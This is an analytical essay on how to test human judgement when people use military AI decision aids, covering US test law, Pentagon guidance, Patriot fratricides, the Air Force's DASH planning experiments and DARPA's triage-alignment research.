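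By law, a major defence programme must complete initial operational testing before it goes beyond low-rate production, the small first batches that supply equipment for tests. The law defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions with typical military users. Computer modelling alone does not count. In principle, this rule is much stronger than the FDA's, which often lets a manufacturer sell medical software without showing how typical clinicians use it.

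Decision-support software can easily fall outside the rule. The rule covers major programmes, which qualify mainly by cost, and it depends on a full-production stage that software doesn't have. The department can also buy software through a separate route whose programmes don't count as major, whatever they cost. The director can still choose to oversee such a programme, and other test policies may apply, but the legal barrier before full production doesn't apply. The department's 2026 push to field AI quickly adds to the pressure to shorten any remaining testing.

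Officials may not know which programmes need special tests. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) reports that when the Pentagon's AI centre asked acquisition programmes whether they involved AI, none replied, though the centre itself had counted several hundred that did. Porter and colleagues suggest that budgets or politics may have contributed to the lack of replies, but vague definitions of AI also make it easy for a programme to exclude itself.

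In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said the cut would remove redundant work that the law did not require. The office kept its legal duties, so a smaller staff has to oversee tests that AI is making more complicated. Only Congress can abolish the director's post, but the office could keep all its powers and still have too few people to examine how a crew used a target list.

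### The 2024 guidance on testing people with AI

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced four test frameworks on 20 May 2024 (CDAO, 2024). One covers human systems integration, the discipline of fitting people, equipment, training and procedures together. The others cover AI models, the integration of systems, and operational testing. A year earlier, the National Academies had listed human systems integration among the areas where AI testing fell short.

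The human systems integration guidance, dated April 2024, lists 13 concepts for a test team to consider, including mental models, boundary awareness, situational awareness, and trust and reliance. It calls for evidence from users' behaviour, their survey answers and their explanations in interviews. Each can correct a misreading of the others. For example, if a Patriot crew holds fire on a false missile track, the log records a correct decision, but an interview might reveal that the crew had not seen the track. A survey might show that another crew trusted the software completely and held fire only because someone told them to over the radio.

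The tester has to interview the crew soon after the event, before they learn the outcome. A tactical director who knows he has shot down a friendly aircraft may sincerely remember doubts he never had. The tester can ask the crew what they believed the system was doing, then compare their answer with the system's record.

The guidance also warns against "golden crews", operators who are unrepresentative because they are unusually skilled or well prepared. A programme under pressure to pass has a strong incentive to use them. Armed Forces Journal reports that when ordinary Patriot units visited a facility with advanced training equipment, its staff often had to give them extensive remedial training first. A test with the facility's instructors at the controls would have shown how well skilled operators could supervise Patriot, but almost nothing about how well the crews in Kuwait would do it.

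Hawley himself wants expert users to help developers during design, because they can recognise what a tool gets wrong. That is compatible with the warning, provided the final test uses ordinary crews. But if ordinary crews fail, the tester cannot tell whether the tool or their training is at fault. Testing some crews with the usual training and others with additional training would show how much of the problem training can fix, and whether the service would have to pay for the additional training.

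### Mental models and the limits of the tool

A mental model is a user's understanding of how the system works and what it will do next. The tactical director in the second shootdown apparently had a wrong mental model, or lost track of the system's mode under pressure. He thought ready launchers would wait for another order.

Testers can measure a crew's mental model of the system by asking for predictions. They pause an exercise, show the crew the settings and tracks, and ask what the system will do if, for example, someone returns a launcher to ready. The score is the share of correct predictions. Some of the situations should be unfamiliar, because a crew can memorise the answers to drills without understanding the system. Asking people whether they understand the system is much less useful, since the director would presumably have said yes.

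Crews' predictions also show where the design needs to change. If most crews wrongly expect the launchers to wait, something important is probably hard to see in the interface, and displaying the firing mode more clearly may help more than another hour of training. If only a few crews get it wrong, training is a more plausible remedy.

Boundary awareness means knowing where the tool stops being reliable. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle" because they handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. A crew with good boundary awareness would have known that a descending aircraft could resemble an anti-radiation missile and been warier near an airbase.

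To test this, testers can present some situations within the conditions the tool was designed for and others outside them, and ask users to say whether they expect the tool to be reliable before they see its output. Suppose two crews both correctly raise doubts in 70% of the situations outside the tool's limits, but the first also raises doubts in 20% of those within the limits and the second in 70%. Only the first crew shows any knowledge of where the limits lie, because the second doubts the tool equally often in both kinds of situation. A tester who recorded only the doubts raised outside the limits would rate the two crews the same.

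Testers can cover only the limits they know about, and a new tool's developers may not have found them all. Operators also need to be able to recognise an unfamiliar failure, such as a flight path that no missile could follow. Testers can check this by withholding one known weakness from the training material and seeing whether crews discover it from the evidence on their screens.

### Measuring situational awareness

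Hawley cites a common definition of situational awareness that has three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An air defence operator might see a track (perception), recognise it as an aircraft returning to base (comprehension), and expect it to turn towards the runway (projection). The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a track on their screen but lacked the information to understand it.

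The best-known measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s:

1. The crew carries out a mission in a simulator.
2. At a moment they cannot predict, the tester freezes the simulation and blanks the screens.
3. The crew answers questions such as where the aircraft are, which of them are friendly and which will soon come within range.
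4. The mission resumes, and the tester later compares the answers with the simulator's record.

The questions should cover each of the three levels separately. Suppose a crew answers 90% of the questions about aircraft positions correctly but only 40% of those about where the aircraft are going. The 65% average would hide that they are reading the screen without following the situation. The freezes also need careful timing, because freezes during quiet periods might miss the loss of awareness that matters most, which comes in what an Army general described to Hawley as the "one minute of panic" after nearly 24 hours of boredom.

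Critics of the technique say that blanking the screen tests memory rather than awareness. An operator who knows where to find an aircraft's altitude on the display may not bother to remember it. Testers can instead leave the display on, ask questions while the mission continues, and record how long each answer takes. This is closer to how people use screens, but the questions add work and may draw the crew's attention to something they had missed. Testers could use each method in a different session to see whether the results depend on the method.

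Questionnaires on situational awareness are inexpensive and don't interrupt the exercise. But people who have missed an aircraft don't know they missed it, so the least aware crew may rate itself highly. The ratings are still useful because comparing them with the simulator scores can identify crews that are confident but wrong, which are more dangerous than crews that know they have lost track of the situation.

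Good awareness does not guarantee a good decision, and a bad score isn't always the crew's fault. If the crew could not have answered a question from the information they had, the fault lies with the sensors or the communications. Testers should therefore check beforehand whether a well-informed person could get the answer from that console. In Kuwait, even a well-informed person might not have been able to identify the Tornado from the console.

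### Trust, reliance and orders to use the system

The 2024 guidance and Porter and colleagues both address whether operators trust a system, or rely on it, as much as its performance warrants. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. Testers measure trust with surveys and reliance with logs.

An operator's confidence in the software can be right on average but wrong in particular conditions. Suppose the software identifies aircraft correctly 95% of the time in open airspace and 65% of the time near a busy airbase, and a test has equal numbers of both. An operator who says she is 80% confident in every identification matches the software's average accuracy. But she trusts it too little in open airspace and too much near the base, where friendly aircraft are most common. Testers need to compare confidence with accuracy in each condition separately, then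 check whether her decisions match her stated confidence.

According to the guidance, an operational test can't readily show whether a crew would choose to rely on a system if they were free not to, because the crew has to use the system for the testers to learn anything about it. A two-stage protocol can still show how the crew treats each piece of advice. But an operator who follows orders to consult a target list during the test may ignore it once the testers leave, or may stop consulting anything else.

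After the first Patriot shootdown, units improvised a way to limit the automation by putting the launchers on standby. This procedure created the conditions for the second shootdown. A test in which crews followed the manual exactly would have included neither the procedure nor the confusion it caused.

Testers could add sessions in which using the tool is optional. Each crew would have the software, the raw sensor data and a radio link to headquarters, with realistic delays for each. Testers would log what the crew consulted, in what order, and when they stopped looking. If crews used the software in 90% of cases with an observer present and 50% without one, 50% would be the better forecast of how often they would use it in the field. Testers should also ask crews how they would work around the tool's faults, and then test those workarounds.

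When use is optional, crews may reserve the tool for hard cases. Testers would still need sessions with randomly assigned use to measure the tool's effect, and should treat the optional sessions as evidence about crews' habits.

### What the 2025 guidebook adds

In February 2025 the Pentagon extended these ideas to the design stage in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*. The guidebook incorporates the CDAO's frameworks and includes a table of recommended actions for human systems integration. Under this guidance, test teams should join a project from the beginning and test human-machine teaming and calibrated trust early enough to influence the system and the plans for using it. At least as written, the guidance answers Hawley's complaint that such testing comes too late.

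The guidebook focuses on machine learning and excludes software that follows rules written by people, on the ground that ordinary software testing can handle it. Patriot seems to have used such software, since the Ministry of Defence says the criteria behind the Tornado's misclassification were programmed into its computer. Ordinary testing may be enough for the code, but Patriot's operators still had to decide when to believe the system. A programme manager who treats a rule-based tool as ordinary software could therefore overlook the problem that killed the Tornado's crew.

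The first edition also leaves fuller treatment of generative AI to later editions, although a language model that drafts courses of action needs testing for its effect on human judgement at least as much as an image classifier does. A companion, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers systems that remove or greatly reduce the operator's involvement, so it is not mainly about people who make decisions with a machine's advice.

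The 2024 guidance is not binding, and the department presents the February 2025 guidebook as guidance too, based on consensus. A programme can follow the advice on mental models and ignore the advice on reliance, or test both with a hand-picked expert crew. Neither document gives a commander a legal right to refuse a tool on the grounds that nobody tested its users. The guidance will matter most where a contract, a test plan or a senior official makes it a requirement, with the crews, measures and passing score agreed before the results are known.

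## The US Air Force's DASH experiments: speed and quality of plans

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has had a good opportunity to study how people use AI, as the Pentagon's guidance recommends. In a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software developers spend about two weeks building planning tools. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a mission, try the tools in simulated combat. In the third round, the Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's plans workable, against 48% of the plans that people made without AI. This result compares software with people, so it doesn't show whether people who use the software can tell a good plan from a bad one.

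### The three rounds of 2025

The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and each round in 2025 covered one of them.

DASH 1, in April, was about deciding what to do with something that appears on the battlefield, such as a target to attack or a unit to resupply. According to an official release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their existing equipment, then a similar one with prototypes from four companies and an Air Force team.

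In July, DASH 2 tested tools for choosing the best available weapon for a target. Six companies and an Air Force team took part. DefenseScoop, whose reporter watched some of the event, describes 45-minute simulations in which developers often sat beside the battle managers and used their comments to improve the software. The tools ranked the available weapons and often gave reasons for the ranking.

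DASH 3, held in September, required whole plans, which the military calls courses of action. A plan for a bomber, for instance, might cover its route, refuelling and protection from air defences. Seven development teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

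| Round | People alone | Software | People using the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | No separate figures published | Answered more than twice as many problems as people and gave three times as many valid solutions, with a similar error rate | Average decision time fell seven-fold |
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, with a similar error rate to people's | No figures published |
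| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans workable | Up to 90% faster, 97% of the best tool's plans workable | No figures published |

### Checking the figures

The 97% score is the best tool's alone. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports it as the score of "AI systems" in general, but the Air Force's release includes no scores for the other tools.

The speed figures are harder to reconcile. A 90% cut from 19 minutes leaves just under two minutes, but Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, also says the software produced plans in less than one minute, a cut of about 95%. For DASH 2, he told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude's figures, 16 minutes for the humans and 8 seconds for the machines, make them 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans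 can* (2025) calculates 400 times by dividing each side's time by the number of plans it produced. Some of these differences may come from timing different things, so a claimed speed-up means little unless the Air Force specifies what it timed.

Quality was a clear problem in DASH 2. Ohlund said that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. The higher figure is a projection. Claude told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that some plans paired a target with an infrared-guided weapon when the weather was cloudy. An operator can easily miss an error like that, because the weapon suits the target and only the weather makes it a bad choice.

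Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3, the incorrect or irrelevant outputs that language models sometimes produce. Even the best tool still produced some unworkable plans. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, and staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand, so the tools may have had little chance to repeat the mistake with infrared weapons.

### What the 97% and 48% can support

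The 48% figure is a poor measure of how well battle managers plan in their ordinary work. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that his team deliberately took operators outside their normal training, gave them one hour for problems involving several military domains, and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Operators also had to use unclassified approximations of the networks and data they knew.

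The operators and the tools both received about 20 pages of briefing documents, with statistics on missiles and jammers. People often forgot or misremembered the statistics, while the best tools retained everything. The company behind the 97% figure had also reorganised the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Some of the gap may therefore reflect access to data more than skill in planning. To check this, testers could give another group of operators a well-organised, searchable copy of the same data without any AI.

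These conditions are defensible because crews in a real war could face unfamiliar problems with very little time, and a tool that helps them then would be valuable. But the Air Force would need a separate test on familiar problems before it could conclude that the software plans better than trained specialists.

Selecting the best tool after seeing the scores also exaggerates its quality. Suppose all seven tools would produce 85% workable plans in the long run, and each submits 30 plans. Their scores will differ by chance, and the highest of the seven will be about 93% on average. The usual remedy is to test the top-scoring tool again on new problems. The comparison is also uneven because it sets the best tool against people's overall score of 48%, and the best crew may have scored well above that.

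The Air Force graded the plans itself, and neither its release nor Breaking Defense mentions whether the graders knew which plans came from software. Graders may recognise a machine's plan from its layout, so testers could put all the plans into one format and remove the times. They could also have two specialists from outside the programme grade each plan independently. The release also omits the number of plans, the number of operators and the criteria for a workable plan. Without these, outsiders cannot estimate the uncertainty in either percentage or repeat the comparison.

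Even if the 48% figure is accurate, it does not mean that crews failed half the time, because a commander carries out only one plan. If a crew drafts three plans, each with an independent 48% chance of being workable, at least one will be workable 86% of the time. The result then depends on whether someone picks a workable plan, as it also does when a tool offers ten.

### People against machines and people with machines

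In a contest between people and software, each side makes plans separately and graders compare them. To test how well people use the software, graders should mark what people decide after receiving its plans. An operator with the 97% tool could exceed 97% by repairing its few bad plans. If she replaced a random third of its plans with her own, at 48%, she would fall to about 81%. The DASH 3 figures can't show which outcome is more likely.

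The Air Force designed DASH 1 and DASH 2 to compare people with and without tools, but the only measured result it has published from them about people using the software is the seven-fold reduction in decision time. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that researchers collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2, but gives no numbers.

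The release includes one participant's account of DASH 3, from First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen. She began as a sceptic but came to trust the tools, and she described some of their plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. She noticed that the plans were incomplete, which is encouraging, but her account can't show how often operators overlooked a fault.

Some of the seven-fold improvement may have come from practice, because all the battle managers worked without the tools first. In a crossover study, half of them would have started with the tools. The participants had also advised the developers, so they may have known the software's faults better than later users would, or liked it more because they had helped to shape it. A final test therefore needs crews who have never seen the tool.

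Speed can also come from checking less. Let $T$ be the time a person takes to make a plan alone, and $c$ the time needed to check someone else's plan properly. Even if the software produced a plan instantly, a careful operator could speed up by no more than

$$\frac{T}{c}$$

If making a plan takes 19 minutes and checking one takes four, a tool that drafts plans for operators to check can speed up the work by just under five-fold at most. A larger gain would mean that operators were cutting the check short. The Air Force hasn't published how long operators spent checking the tools' output in DASH 1, so the seven-fold gain in that experiment could reflect faster drafting, less checking or both.

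In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An operator who spent ten seconds on each solution would need nearly 17 hours to review one tool's output. In practice, she can examine only the solutions near the top of the list, so the software's ranking determines which ones she considers. A test should therefore include cases in which the software wrongly ranks a good solution far down the list.

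### Measuring whether operators judge the plans

Testers could learn much more from experiments like DASH by recording which plans operators reject, which options they add and what reasons they can give. To measure how well operators reject bad plans, specialists would grade the plans before operators saw them. Suppose a tool produces 70 workable plans and 30 unworkable ones. An operator who rejects 60% of the unworkable plans and 10% of the workable ones approves 12 unworkable plans and 63 workable ones, so 16% of the plans she approves are unworkable. If she approved everything, the share would be 30%. With a tool as good as the best in DASH 3, only about three plans in 100 would be unworkable, so testers would have to plant errors, as medical researchers do.

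Operators should also get credit for repairing a plan. Claude pointed out that some of the DASH 2 plans needed only a small addition to work. An operator who swaps the infrared weapon for one that works through cloud has used better judgement than one who throws the whole plan away.

Evaluators should report rejection rates separately for problems inside and outside each operator's speciality. Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's battle management programmes, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for keeping AI's uses narrow at first, so that operators have a sense of what the results should look like. Operators were less likely to have that sense in DASH, which included Army, Navy, space and cyber systems. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems.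 He also found the exercise valuable because it made him consider a space sensor where he would normally have sent a reconnaissance aircraft. A tool may help most with systems its user doesn't know, where the user is also least able to catch its mistakes.

Testers can count the options that operators add to the tool's list to see whether they think beyond it. A low count is ambiguous, because the list may already contain every sensible option. To resolve this, testers can remove a good option that specialists have identified in advance, then compare how often operators propose it with and without the tool. If 60% of crews propose it without the tool and 25% with it, the list is probably narrowing their search. Testers should also count the good options that crews adopt only because the tool suggested them, or they will miss the benefit that Mucheberger described.

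Testers can examine operators' reasons by hiding the screen soon after a decision and asking why the operator chose this plan over the next best, and what would make it fail. Many DASH 2 tools displayed their reasoning, so an operator might just repeat it. Better questions ask for something the tool didn't display, such as what the operator would change if the refuelling aircraft arrived 20 minutes late. Testers could also ask the same questions after unaided runs to learn how much operators normally remember, and check the software's log to see whether operators had opened the information they cite.

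### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three decisions from 2025 into one experiment, called MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes a chain in which one tool recommended what to do about a target, another matched weapons to that action, and a third built the full plan. Members of the Space Force joined the crews.

Errors can accumulate in such a chain. If each tool is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. An operator who sees a polished final plan may not realise that the first tool misjudged the target. Testers could put an error in the first step and see whether operators trace the problem back to it.

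The Air Force asked the MASH crews to act as "expert evaluators" and look for weaknesses in the software's logic. This is closer to a test of judgement than anything it reported from 2025, although finding faults on request is easier than noticing one in the middle of a mission. The number and quality of plans rose in the second week, which could reflect better software, more practice or both. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could complete five or six in the same time with the tool. That is roughly 8 to 12 minutes per task, but he didn't say how much of that time the team spent checking. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said the analysis was still under way and described early trends only in speed and the number of options.

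Another DASH round followed in July, according to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, dates the official announcement to 8 September. In that announcement, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley reports that software assessed runs in real time, with and without the companies' tools, and showed the measurements to operators and developers. If those measurements favour speed, they could encourage operators to approve plans quickly.

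Elizabeth Frost, who led the July round for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that good human-machine teaming can free up operators' mental resources. The announcement includes no figures and doesn't establish whether operators used the spare attention to check the plans. Because the rules of engagement changed during the simulation, testers could check this by withholding a rule change from the software and counting how many operators stop a plan that now breaks the rules.

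Ohlund also wants battle managers to face ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". Graders can reject a plan that breaks a rule or leaves an aircraft without enough fuel, but they can't score the choice between two workable plans as right or wrong. They would have to examine how the operator weighed the risks of each.

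## Battlefield triage: testing judgement when no answer is correct

A combat medic reaches five wounded soldiers after an explosion. One will die unless she works on him for the next half hour. The other four are less badly hurt, but one or two of them may die in that time. Experienced medics disagree about such cases, and more training wouldn't necessarily change that, because they differ in how they weigh the number of survivors against the needs of the worst wounded.

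Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both depend on a right answer, so neither can be measured here. If the medic first chooses the four, then sees advice to treat the one and changes her mind, a tester can record the switch but can't call it correct or incorrect. Using the majority view of experts as the right answer doesn't help much. If 60 experienced medics in 100 would treat the four, a tool that always recommended the majority's choice would score 100%, and the tester would have to mark the other 40 medics wrong for defensible decisions.

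### Profiles in place of right answers

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called In the Moment in 2022 to deal with this problem. Its call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), explains that people often decide whether to field a system by comparing its decisions with known right answers. Where there are none, it proposes basing trust on how closely the software resembles trusted human experts. DARPA wants software that can make triage decisions with no human in the loop, which goes beyond decision support. But its experiments still examine human judgement, because they study how people decide whether to hand over a decision.

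The resemblance concerns "decision-making attributes", the priorities and habits that shape a hard choice apart from the expert's competence. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) takes its attributes from earlier literature and interviews with triage experts. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, worked mainly with two: how strongly a person favours saving the most lives, and how strongly they favour patients likely to function well afterwards. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four others. They measured how far people favour patients who were not to blame for the situation, favour their own unit, protect themselves, and search for more casualties instead of staying with the ones they have.

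To measure an attribute, researchers give people a series of short dilemmas called probes. A typical probe from Cohn and colleagues presents two casualties and five possible courses of action. Someone who consistently chooses the casualties most likely to survive gets a high score for saving lives, while consistently choosing the most critical gives a low one. They store the scores as a distribution instead of an average because a medic may have good reasons to vary her choices. She might start with the patients who are easiest to save and turn to the critical ones once enough of the others are safe.

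A reliable profile requires many answers. Cohn and colleagues estimated that they needed 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario. They used about 12 per attribute in one experiment and six per scenario in the next, and relied on statistical smoothing to compensate. If each probe had only two options, a medic who favours the larger group 70% of the time could easily choose it in anywhere from 5 to 11 of 12 probes, so she might appear to have no clear preference or an almost absolute one.

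### Tuning the AI and scoring the match

Kitware, a DARPA contractor, explains in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* how its developers tune an AI to a profile. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and simple arithmetic then picks the option closest to the target. Suppose that, for rewarding moral merit, treating a thief first is rated 0.1 and treating the person who tried to stop him first is rated 0.8. If the target is 0.9, the AI chooses to treat the person who tried to stop the thief first, and if the target is 0.2, it chooses the thief. *ALIGN* (2025) demonstrates the same reversal with a thief and a bystander. Developers can also tune the AI to the profile of a group of trusted experts.

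In *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the researchers score such an AI by how often it picks the option closest to its target. This measures whether the tuning worked, and it needs no human participants. To compare an AI with a particular person, Cohn and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If $p_i$ is the share of the person's answers that fall in category $i$, $q_i$ is the AI's share and $m_i$ is the average of the two, the divergence is

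$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If a medic favours the larger group in 80% of cases, the divergence is about 0.07 when the AI does so in 50% of cases and about 0.28 when the AI does so in 20%.

The measure can miss disagreements on individual cases. If a medic and an AI each favoured the larger group in half of the cases, but never in the same ones, their distributions would match perfectly even though they disagreed every time. Cohn and colleagues later compared each answer with those of a reference group on the same probe, which should reveal some of these disagreements.

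### Does resemblance make people delegate?

DARPA defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision. In the programme's experiments, participants typically answer probes, then review the decisions of several unnamed decision-makers, rate how much they trust each one, and say whether they would delegate to it.

In the first proper test of the idea, Cohn and colleagues recruited 32 military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics, and found that alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. They then shortened the scenarios, added injury severity scores to make the trade-offs clearer, and ran another study. This time alignment predicted trust and delegation for saving lives, but not reliably for quality of life. When they rescored the same data using the reference group, it did so for both attributes. The new scoring method may well be better,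 but changing methods after a disappointing result makes a chance finding more likely, so this result needs to be confirmed in a new sample.

Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, used a simpler definition of alignment. They showed 263 civilians without medical training a decision-maker that made either the same choice they had made in a similar case or the opposite one. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the choices matched ($p = 0.02$). This may only show that people trust those who agree with them. Smith and colleagues also conclude that explanations helped most when participants already agreed with the AI, but their estimates suggest, if anything, the opposite, and none of the effects of explanations was statistically significant.

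The best evidence comes from McVay and colleagues, who report results for 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. Each participant saw decisions by an AI tuned to resemble them, an untuned baseline AI and an AI tuned to differ from them. Alignment predicted trust only weakly, with a correlation of 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once, or about 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, they picked the aligned one 85% of the time.

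Kitware describes DARPA's target for the programme's second phase as raising the preference for aligned over baseline systems from 60% to 85%. However, Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same figures as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI. The experiment supports only the first description, because a medic who would rather make every decision herself still has to choose one of the two AIs. To measure delegation, testers would have to let participants keep the decision or give it to a human colleague.

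### The British trials

In October 2025, British and American scientists took the programme's methods to Merville Barracks in Colchester and to Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes the procedure. Medics first worked through desktop scenarios that measured their priorities, then through simulated mass-casualty events in virtual reality. The scenarios covered quality of life, number of lives, whether to treat an attacker or a victim first, and whether to favour someone from a similar military background when the injuries were comparable. An AI then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or didn't. The participants reviewed the lead medic's responses and decided whether they would trust this medic enough to delegate to them. They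 learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

Virtual reality is a useful addition because a medic may answer a written dilemma differently when casualties are in front of her. McVay and colleagues report that desktop answers predicted several kinds of behaviour in virtual reality, including the order of treatment and evacuation decisions, but they give no effect sizes. Dstl hasn't said how many people took part, and no results appear to have been published by early October 2026.

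Concealing the AI lets the researchers study the effect of shared priorities separately from people's opinions of machines, but the trials can't show whether medics would delegate to something they knew was an AI. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to make life-and-death decisions and another in which people were more willing to delegate to an AI. Testers could find out for a particular tool by telling a random half of the participants that it is an AI.

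### Why willingness to delegate is the wrong thing to maximise

People might delegate more readily to a system that mirrors them simply because it rarely gives them a reason to stop and think. A medic who undervalues disabled patients would find an AI with the same bias reassuring. Cohn and colleagues warn that personalisation could amplify individual biases and lead to outcomes that depart from medical standards. DARPA's method of choosing attributes offers little protection against this. According to DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the agency has no fixed list and is looking for attributes that predict trust, which would include any that led people to trust an AI unwisely.

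Shared values are also only one thing to consider when deciding whether to delegate to an AI. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that a person should weigh them against how accurately the AI understands the situation and what actions it can take, and concludes that delegating in a specific context can be the best choice even when the AI's values differ significantly from the person's. Suppose one AI shares a medic's priorities exactly but misjudges injuries in 20% of cases, and another misjudges them in only 5% but has priorities that would change the decision in 8%. If every misjudgement leads to a decision she wouldn't have made had she known the facts, and the two problems are independent, the first AI acts as she would have wanted in 80% of cases and the second in about 87%. She should choose the second, even though the first would score higher on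 alignment.

DARPA can reply that its goal is AI that "we're willing to trust", "and not be foolish to do so", and that it has involved ethical and legal advisers. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, presents the alignment score as a way to establish "appropriate trust". DARPA also treats competence separately, so developers could check by ordinary means that an AI reads injuries correctly and use alignment only for the choices that medical knowledge leaves open. Somebody's values will guide those choices in any case. DARPA notes that the makers of self-driving cars can build in attitudes to risk without involving the eventual users. An AI tuned to the medic would at least follow her priorities when she can't reach every casualty.

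This is a good argument for making the AI adjustable, but not for measuring success by delegation. Cognitive autonomy includes being able to revise a judgement, whereas a profile records only how someone answered a few earlier dilemmas. The experiments by Cohn, Smith, McVay and their colleagues also varied the AI's choices or priorities but not its medical competence, so they can't show whether people would notice medical errors by an AI with priorities like their own.

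Some triage decisions are plainly wrong even where no single one is right, so testers can check whether medics miss more errors when an AI shares their priorities. They could plant the same medical error, such as overlooking a blocked airway, in the decisions of an AI whose priorities match the medic's and of one whose priorities differ. If medics catch 40% of the errors when the priorities match and 60% when they differ, sharing priorities with the AI has made them less watchful. The law also rules out some decisions. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded soldier before another, so an AI that faithfully follows the profile of a medic who favours her own unit could make unlawful decisions. If she refuses to delegate to that AI, testers should count the refusal in her favour.

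### Measures that need no right answer

When medicine and law leave a choice open, testers can still examine how a person decides, for example by asking medics to state their reasons beforehand and checking whether they act on them. If a medic says that a casualty's unit shouldn't matter, the tester gives her pairs of cases that differ only in the unit, with the two cases in each pair spaced well apart. If she treats 90% of the pairs alike without the tool and 70% with it, the tool has probably led her to act on something she rejects. She may also have changed her mind for a good reason, so the tester should ask about each inconsistent pair before counting it against her. Consistency alone doesn't show good judgement, since a person can apply a bad principle consistently.

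Probes with fixed answers can't reveal the range of options a medic considers, but DARPA's definition of a probe also allows open-ended questions, which let people give their own answers. Testers can then compare the options people name with and without the tool, as with the Air Force's planners. An experienced medic may recognise a sensible plan at once and consider few others, so a short list matters mainly if the same person's list is longer without the tool.

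Expert panels can judge the decisions themselves, provided they don't know which ones involved AI. Each expert would mark each decision as defensible or not, and the panel wouldn't have to agree on the best one. If at least four of five experts reject 6% of the decisions that medics made alone and 11% of those they made with the tool, the tool may be making decisions worse, even though nobody has defined a right answer. As with the Air Force's plans, testers should put the medics' reasons into a common format. They should also ask the panel to guess which decisions involved AI. Panel members can share a bias, so they should come from different services and specialities.

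Drift is the gradual movement of a person's choices towards the tool's. To measure it, testers record each medic's unaided choices, then randomly assign her a tool that gives either high or low priority to saving the most lives. After several weeks, they test her again without the tool. In an invented example, both groups start at 0.50 on this priority. The group using a tool set at 0.9 finishes at 0.58, and the group using one set at 0.1 finishes at 0.46. The groups are now 0.12 apart, which is 15% of the 0.8 difference between the tools' settings.

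A tool that mirrors its user won't shift her average choice, but it could make her choices more rigid. A medic who used to turn to the critical patients once enough others were safe might stop doing so if the AI kept repeating her usual preference. Testers should therefore compare the spread of her choices as well as the average, and check whether she still adapts to changing circumstances.

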